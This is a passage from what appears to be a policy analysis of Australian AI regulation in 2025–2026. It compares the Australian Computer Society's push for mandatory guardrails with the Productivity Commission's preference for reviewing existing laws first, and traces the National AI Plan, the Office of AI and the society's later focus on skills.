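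The two sides therefore disagreed less than the headlines suggested, and mainly about the order of work. Both also appealed to businesses' need for certainty. In the Productivity Commission's announcement, Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide AI rules could make Australia "fall behind the curve". The final report added that companies wouldn't know what a new law meant until courts had tested it. The ACS thought an unfinished proposal created just as much uncertainty.

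Evidence from companies to the inquiry gives both sides some support. The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know whether the guardrails were still coming, when, and who in the supply chain would be legally responsible. A firm decision either way would have answered at least the first question.

The ACS release is short and names no particular harm that existing law fails to cover. Others argued its case better. ADM+S told the inquiry that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply to AI systems because the systems are so complex and opaque, and that an overarching law would help those laws work. The Human Technology Institute proposed a quick, high-level review of the gaps alongside the work on guardrails, which is close to what the ACS had in mind. The commissioners answered that guardrails couldn't be fitted properly to the rest of the law if they were designed before the reviews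 were finished. They accepted that legal responsibility can be harder to establish when AI is involved, but thought the remedy would differ from one law to another.

The commissioners have the better argument about design, because nobody benefits from doing the same safety paperwork twice. The ACS's worry about timing is also reasonable. The commissioners wanted the reviews done "as soon as possible" but set no date, and a pause that depends on reviews across most areas of law could last a long time. Robodebt supports both arguments, since it was already illegal but ran for years before the law stopped it.

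The commissioners met the ACS during the inquiry, but it isn't among the named submitters. They consulted Weatherall individually, and she also signed a submission with seven other people. A Peter Leonard made three submissions. He is probably the committee's founding chair, but the list gives no affiliation for him.

### The National AI Plan and the ACS's turn to skills

The government's National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, relies on Australia's existing, largely technology-neutral laws. The commissioners welcomed this as a move away from the guardrails. In their final report, dated eight days later, they called the guardrails a "previous proposal" and dropped their separate recommendation to pause them. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, instead lists reviews of particular areas, such as healthcare and medical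 software. The government also promised an AI Safety Institute to test systems, monitor risks and support regulators.

The ACS welcomed the plan. Its summary for members, *Australia’s New National AI Plan* (2025), quotes Griggs as wanting "a greater focus on skills investment". The summary's nine highlights include the new institute and the guidance on labelling AI-generated content, but not what happened to the guardrails. The ACS had urged the government four months earlier not to delay the guardrails, and it did not explain why it dropped the subject.

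Walsh was much less satisfied, telling the National Press Club in February 2026 that Australia's approach to AI regulation was inadequate and exposed the country to significant risks, according to ABC News' *AI Expert Warns Australia Is Unprepared for 'Supercharged' Harms* (2026). He compared the situation with the unresolved problems of social media. Walsh left the ACS committee around this time, and the ABC report describes him only as an AI expert.

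The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the Senate committee on 1 April, more than 16 months after the committee had called for a dedicated law. By July the government was again taking a firmer line on AI. In *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*, the legal scholar Matulionyte (2026) described Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement of new national standards and an Office of AI in his own department. Clayton Utz lawyers Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026) interpreted his speech in *From Principles to Power Points* as a clear signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions.

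The government followed this with consumer safety priorities on 20 July, and parliament set up a joint committee on AI a month later. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists copyright, consumer protection, deepfakes and cyber security among the areas being considered for AI-specific reform. So far this looks more like the commissioners' approach of fixing one area of law at a time than a revival of the guardrails, although the commissioners would have tried technology-neutral changes first.

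The ACS's own statements in 2026 were mostly about skills. In May ACS (2026) supported the federal Budget's A$70 million in AI Accelerator grants and its skills measures. In July ACS (2026) welcomed the Office of AI, which the new chief executive, Prins Ralston, hoped would connect policy, standards and workforce planning. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Australian Computer Society backs Office of AI plan* that the society urged ministers to give skills and professional recognition as much attention as regulation. That advice may well be sound, but the ACS has a financial interest in it because it earns money from certifying professionals and assessing their skills.

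Eight days later, ACS's *Shaping AI = Skilling Our People* (2026) argued that regulation, infrastructure and investment would not be enough to shape AI, and that Australia should treat AI and cyber security skills as "core national infrastructure". When South Australia decided in August to hold a royal commission on AI, ACS (2026) welcomed it and similarly warned that AI infrastructure would not reach its potential if people lacked the skills to use it.

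Some of the ACS's requests later became policy. It had called for coordinated regulation in 2023, and coordination is a main purpose of the Office of AI. It had recommended frameworks to help companies adopt AI, and the government published its Guidance for AI Adoption about two years later. The National AI Plan also included short courses and postgraduate scholarships in AI, though the ACS considered its spending on skills too low. There is no evidence that the ACS's requests led to any of these measures, and almost any technology association would have asked for coordination and training. The ACS's clearest request about the law was to continue with mandatory guardrails, but the government dropped them.
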